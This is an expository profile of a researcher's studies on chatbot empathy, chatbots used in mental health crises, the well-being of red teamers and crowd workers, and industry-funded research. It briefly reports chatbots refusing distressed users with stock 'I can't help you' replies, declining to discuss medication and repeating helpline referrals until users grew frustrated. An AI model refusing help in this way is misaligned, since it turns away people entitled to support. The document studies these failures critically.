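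People thought empathy was relevant to 46% of the replies, and most conversations went well. The main result was that conversations with even one poorly rated reply had overall empathy scores 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale, after allowing for the chatbot, the topic and the participant's characteristics. People were also less willing to use the chatbot again after these conversations. Instructing GPT-4 to be empathetic raised its score by 0.35 points.

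The effect of one poor reply may be smaller than it looks. Each participant rated both the replies and the conversation after it ended, so someone who came away annoyed may have marked a reply down. The participants' comments are more convincing. One, heartbroken about suing a sister, got a stock apology and a recommendation to see a professional, and described it as a cry for help "met with 'I can't help you'". Another participant, P43, had much the same experience. A third typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, but the chatbot took this to be about adopting a child, a misunderstanding that one question would have cleared up.

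People's ratings on the seven dimensions rose and fell together so closely that Suh and colleagues say they may reflect one underlying quality. Only 8% of the replies that people rated on all seven were good on one dimension and poor on another. The seven dimensions are still useful to a designer, because a problem like "it forgot what I said" is easier to fix than "it lacks empathy".

Software can't yet replace users' own ratings of the conversations. When the researchers had a newer model, GPT-4o, rate them, it matched the users' ratings exactly 49% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common rating. The chatbots in the study were old by the time the paper came out, and the participants probably liked AI more than most people do.

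People wanted much more empathy when they were in distress than when they were learning a skill. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) tried to build a chatbot that adjusts its empathy to the task. They grouped the tasks into four types, and two of the researchers wrote a description of suitable empathy for each type. GPT-4o then rewrote conversations to fit the descriptions. The researchers used the rewritten conversations to train four adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a language model behaves without changing its original weights. They tested the adapters on two small models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Phi-3 (3.8 billion).

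With the adapters, the gap between the empathy people wanted and the empathy they got shrank by 73% on average. The adapters also kept their effect better than written instructions, which lost influence as a conversation grew longer. In one example, a cancer patient who has been getting sympathetic replies asks how a type of immunotherapy works. The unmodified model gives a technical answer and a recommendation to consult a doctor. With the adapter, it explains the treatment and adds that the patient is "doing an amazing job".

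Patients might not like this, since unrealistic cheerfulness is one of the 19 harmful behaviours in the taxonomy. No new users rated the adapted chatbots. The 73% comes from a scoring model that the researchers had trained on the earlier ratings, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.43) with what people had said. The experiment shows that developers can train a small model to follow a chosen style of empathy through a long conversation, but they would still have to ask people whether it is the right style.

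### Chatbots in a crisis

Deciding whether to answer or refuse is hardest when someone is in a mental health crisis, meaning distress has overwhelmed their ability to cope. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

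The team, which again included Ford, Okoli and Suh, worked with the non-profit Mental Health America, whose website and newsletter they used to find 53 adults who had turned to an AI system in a crisis. The researchers collected written accounts from them because writing is less likely than an interview to make someone relive a trauma and is easier to stop. They also interviewed 16 experts: six clinicians and ten advocates for groups such as young people or people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

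The most common trigger was trouble with another person (40%), such as a fight or a death. Four of the 53 were actively suicidal. About a third said they had no friend or professional they could reach at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. A third feared that people would judge them, and 26% did not want to be a burden. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, who was also the source of the problem. The most common reason for using the chatbot was to vent (44%), while others wanted advice or facts about their symptoms.

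Afterwards, 60% did something that research has shown to help in a crisis. They tried a coping exercise the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to someone they knew (18%). Another 16% went to sleep. Nobody reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person found the repeated recommendation so frustrating that it made things worse.

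Ajmani and colleagues concluded that a chatbot should be a bridge to other people. They draw on a standard model of behaviour change, in which a person first thinks about acting, then prepares, then acts. Someone who tells a chatbot about a crisis is already thinking about getting help, but may not be ready to ring a stranger. So the chatbot should help them prepare, for example by working out whom to contact and what to say, while calming any intention to self-harm. The researchers would keep helpline referrals as one option among several. They also say that bridging may be wrong when someone needs help immediately, and that developers still lack good rules for recognising those cases.

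This is a sensible way out of the dilemma in the earlier paper, because the chatbot neither refuses nor acts as a therapist. But the evidence that chatbots already work as bridges is weak. Only 38% of respondents went on to contact another person, and some of them might have done so anyway. The study had no comparison group, and without transcripts it relied on what people remembered. People who came to serious harm after talking to a chatbot were also unlikely to fill in a 45-minute survey.

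In this survey, 79% were satisfied with the conversation. The taxonomy survey required participants to have had a bad experience and this one did not, so neither measures how often chatbots help or harm. The helpline finding is better supported, because earlier research on search engines also found that showing people a helpline number did little to make them call.

The experts also worried that a chatbot can endlessly reassure people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often seek reassurance compulsively. An advocate who runs a support group suggested that a better reply might be "it's OK to not know". She also thought talking to people is more valuable than talking to a chatbot, partly because it is harder.

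Ajmani and colleagues share the concern about dependence. They distinguish a chatbot that leads to human support from one that replaces it, but admit that the two are hard to tell apart. One respondent regularly used AI to get out of bed and brush their teeth, and was embarrassed about it. This could be a useful aid for someone with severe depression or the start of a dependency, and the survey can't show which. The researchers therefore call for validated measures of dependence on AI. Suh had already taken up the subject, and described a study of it in her Forward Future interview in September 2025.

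## The well-being of AI safety workers, her public views and the move to the University of Washington

Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful output. Chatbots refuse to write hate speech partly because people have spent hours getting earlier versions to write it and recording the results. Other workers label violent or abusive text so that software can learn to recognise it. Suh and her colleagues use the term "responsible AI content work" for paid work like this, which exposes people to harmful material to make AI systems safer. Some of these workers develop anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Many are contractors who get no health insurance from the companies they work for, and confidentiality agreements can discourage them from talking about what they have seen.

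### Red teaming and mental health

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025), which Suh co-wrote, argues that the active role of red teamers carries its own risks. Unlike content moderators, who look at material other people made, red teamers help to make it, often while playing the part of someone who would want it, such as a white supremacist. Most of Suh's co-authors were at Northwestern University.

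Their argument starts from a survey of 188 content moderators, in which those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. Taking part in something distressing may be worse than watching it, since American veterans who had killed people in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. One explanation is moral injury, the guilt and shame people feel when they do something they believe is deeply wrong, or fail to prevent it.

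Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not protect red teamers from stress. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner whenever she got an answer wrong. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still measurable, when she communicated only by text.

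Typing at a chatbot is very different from being a soldier, so the analogy shows only that harm is plausible. The direct evidence comes from interviews and press accounts, in which red teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. In one interview study, people who were better at the job felt worse about themselves, but testers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data, and nobody yet knows how common the harm is.

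For protections, they looked to four professions that each share part of the job:

| Profession | What red teamers share with it | What individuals could do | What employers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing harmful characters | Treat the character as a separate person and "de-role" afterwards | Hold group debriefings; provide separate accounts for testing |
| Therapists | Facing harm that never runs out | See their work as part of a wider effort | Vary the assignments |
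| Conflict photographers | Recording what they have witnessed | Learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, and then cut back | Employ staff who know the job and can spot distress |
| Content moderators | Repeating the work day after day | Shrink images and turn off sound | Pay experienced colleagues to give support; report what the work achieved |

Offering counselling may not be enough. In research on moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, those who talked to co-workers were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't show that it fails. But some moderators were also reluctant to use it because they feared that the counsellor would report to their employer, and others because they didn't want to traumatise the counsellor.

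Contractors have the more basic problem of paying for care. Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional body like SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, whose members qualify for health insurance once they earn about $27,540 or work more than 106 days. Such a body could also bargain for time to recover after testing sessions.

Researchers still have to test these measures on red teamers, but varied assignments and paid peer support seem worth trying now. The suggestion that employers present the work as "bearing witness" to potential harm is weaker, because it doesn't reduce workers' exposure and costs much less than insurance. Pendse and colleagues say that coping strategies need to come with changes in how companies employ people.

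### Warning crowd workers

Crowd workers have even less protection. They do small tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, usually alone, and depend on whoever posted a task to tell them what it contains. Alice Qian of Carnegie Mellon University led two studies with Suh on whether workers get a warning about a task's content.

For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who had designed and posted such tasks, 16 from industry and seven from universities. All but one were in the United States. The task designers had no common standard. One assumed crowd workers had already seen the worst of the internet, while another worked out with colleagues how disturbing the material could be. One thought an honest task description was warning enough, another hinted at the content with keywords such as "toxicity", and a third warned that the task could cause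 fear and depression.

Afterwards, the designers often had little idea whether a task had hurt anyone. One had stopped asking for feedback because he or she believed that workers exaggerated their complaints. Another was shocked when a worker wrote that the content had given him PTSD. On one platform, the feedback form appeared only at the end of a task, so the designer could not hear from workers who had quit early because they were upset.

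Task designers also faced little pressure to give warnings. One designer's company had guidelines but no penalty for ignoring them. University ethics boards had exempted all the academics' projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

Many task designers worried that a warning would spoil the data because workers might stay away or answer differently. One, who had people look for bias in job adverts, feared that saying too much would influence what they found. Others thought warnings improved the data, because a worker unprepared for a painful question may type a single word and move on.

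Qian and colleagues call the choice between warnings and good data a false one, and note that little research shows that warnings do damage. But their interviews can't show that warnings are harmless either. To test this, researchers would have to randomly give workers either a specific or a vague warning, then compare the quality of their work and how they felt afterwards.

The next study, *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025), included the workers. The researchers held hour-long design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three representatives of two platforms. They met each person separately so that workers could speak freely about the people who pay them. Participants described an ideal warning and then criticised the researchers' mock-ups.

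Workers wanted to know what a task contained, while many task designers feared that detail would drive people away. They also disagreed on what "sensitive" meant. One task designer took it to mean private information about the workers. Another gave the example of cyberbullying, which upsets people who have been through it. A platform representative said severity ratings were subjective and varied between cultures.

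Filters that hide whole categories of task would help some workers, but others didn't want to lose the income. Filters also require people to know their limits in advance. One worker had to see a violent fight before deciding never to do a task that showed someone getting injured.

Stopping a task halfway was also difficult. One worker found part of a task very stressful but "had no option than to complete it". Several workers wanted partial pay for people who stop because of the content. One task designer agreed and would still have used the unfinished work.

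There was less agreement on pay in general. One worker earned $12.50 an hour, and others thought $30 to $50 would be right. A task designer proposed that platforms charge 2–5% more for such tasks, which would add at most 63 cents to that worker's hourly pay. Another worried that higher pay would tempt vulnerable people to ignore the warnings. This could happen, but it is a poor reason to keep pay low for harmful work.

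One worker thought that whoever set the task should provide the help, and that it was pointless to list another organisation's helpline because "obviously nobody's gonna call the number". The people in Suh's study of chatbots and crises hadn't called helplines either.

Qian and colleagues recommend specific warnings, partial payment for workers who stop mid-task, and preferences that workers can revise. They also ask whether companies should crowdsource this work at all, and suggest replacing small, isolated tasks with collaborative work that gives more context. Partial payment looks the most practical because it doesn't require an agreed definition of "sensitive", although platforms would need to deal with people who start tasks only to collect the money. All 11 workers had recently done such tasks, so the study probably missed those who had found the work unbearable and left.

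### Her public views

Suh set out her broader position in an article that grew out of an online workshop, which Microsoft Research held in October 2022 for more than 60 people, including clinicians, legal scholars, company staff and consumer advocates. Suh, Pendse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking technology innovation for mental health* that all technology affects mental health, whatever its intended purpose. A messaging app can bring people together but also make them feel they must always be available. Even a translation tool could upset someone with an inappropriate translation. Yet regulators concentrate on high-risk medical devices, and makers of everyday products tend to pursue engagement and profit.

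The article makes four recommendations. Companies should set goals for users' mental health alongside their business goals. They should measure their products' effects over time and design the products together with people who have lived experience of mental health problems. Users, teachers and clinicians should learn how technology can help or harm. A coalition of companies, clinicians, policymakers and users should develop standards and hold companies to them, for example through ratings and certifications.

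Suh and colleagues argue that attention to mental health can give a company a competitive advantage, but a company can also make money from an app that people find hard to stop using. Ratings would change companies' incentives only if customers or regulators acted on them.

In her September 2025 interview with Forward Future, Suh said that people tend to "medicalize" the issue by assuming clinicians will eventually work it out, whereas she thought it needed every discipline. She also didn't blame technology alone for rising mental health problems, because that would ignore poor care and the social conditions that make people ill. For the same reason, she thought neither regulating the psychological safety of AI nor "pouring billions of investments" into AI treatments would be enough. Her earlier studies support this view, because they found that chemotherapy and work meetings kept people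 from using help they already had.

Suh expected AI's psychological effects to matter more than its effects on productivity and jobs. Her team was finding that people understood dependence on AI as relying on it to get things done, and that outside forces, such as pressure at work, were imposing this reliance on them. She gave no figures. If the finding holds up, advising people to use chatbots less will not be enough, because some have little choice.

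### "Why should I be doing this research at Microsoft?"

Suh, then on Microsoft Research's Inclusive Futures team, asked herself this question before taking on a project. She also asked why an academic couldn't do the work at a university. She wanted to work on topics where Microsoft's leadership was essential, and named two: standards for the treatment of the crowd and contract workers who help make AI safe, and for the psychological safety of AI itself.

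Her case is strongest for the workers. A company that buys a lot of this labour can require warnings and part payment in its contracts, and its suppliers have to comply. It can also change its own chatbot, something an academic can't do. But other companies may ignore its standards, particularly if following them is expensive or drives users away.

A more serious objection is that the company is then studying harm from its own products and can influence which questions get money and data. Suh told Forward Future that she had "a 100% alignment with product groups". The consumer Copilot team wanted both AI safety and a product that "successfully engages their users". Her questions about handling crises and measuring dependence came directly from that team's needs.

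This arrangement gives her findings a good chance of changing the product. But a product team has little reason to ask for a study that might show that the features people like most are the ones that make them dependent, and outsiders would not know if the company had turned such a study down. Suh herself criticised companies in a 2024 article for putting engagement ahead of mental health.

She did not answer this objection in the interview. Her 2024 proposal for a coalition that would let outsiders rate companies comes closest to a reply. She and her Microsoft colleagues also published a long list of ways chatbots can hurt people, which counts in her favour. A Microsoft fellowship supported both studies of crowd work, and the researchers did not recruit from the sponsoring organisations. This avoided one conflict of interest but excluded Microsoft's own task designers, whose practices the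 company could most easily change.

### The University of Washington

Suh still gave Microsoft as her affiliation in December 2025. By August 2026 she had moved to the Allen School, according to her Rutgers Business School profile, which describes her new work as building "evaluation frameworks and research infrastructure" for AI in mental health. The profile doesn't give a date or reason for the move, and neither she nor the university seems to have announced it publicly. Rutgers also put her on a panel with Marianne Cooper of Stanford University, "Will AI Increase the Mental Load?", scheduled for 20 November 2026.

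An evaluation framework is an agreed way of testing whether a system helps or harms people. There is no agreement yet on what to measure. Suh and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that developers of clinical tools may use a depression questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, while a commercial company may ask whether users are happy with the product. They also thought randomised trials were too expensive and impractical for product development, because products and how people use them keep changing.

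A quicker method is to have experts judge a chatbot's replies, but experts can disagree about what is safe. For example, P43, the anxious respondent, had a chatbot that refused to discuss medication. One clinician might call that reply safe because it contains no dangerous advice, while another might call it unsafe because it turns away someone asking for help.

A high rate of agreement can also be mostly due to chance. Suppose two clinicians each rate 90 of 100 replies as safe. If they had chosen those replies at random, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 85, that is only three more than expected by chance, out of a possible 18. A developer who treated either clinician's ratings as the correct answers would largely be copying that person's opinion.

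Researchers outside Suh's group are working on such tests. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, reported a human validation study of VERA-MH, an open-source safety evaluation. All ten authors are at Spring Health, a mental health company. This kind of validation compares a test with human judgement, so it is only as good as that judgement. Clinicians could agree completely and still approve the reply that made P43 more anxious. To catch that, evaluators also have to ask the users, as Suh did when she measured empathy.
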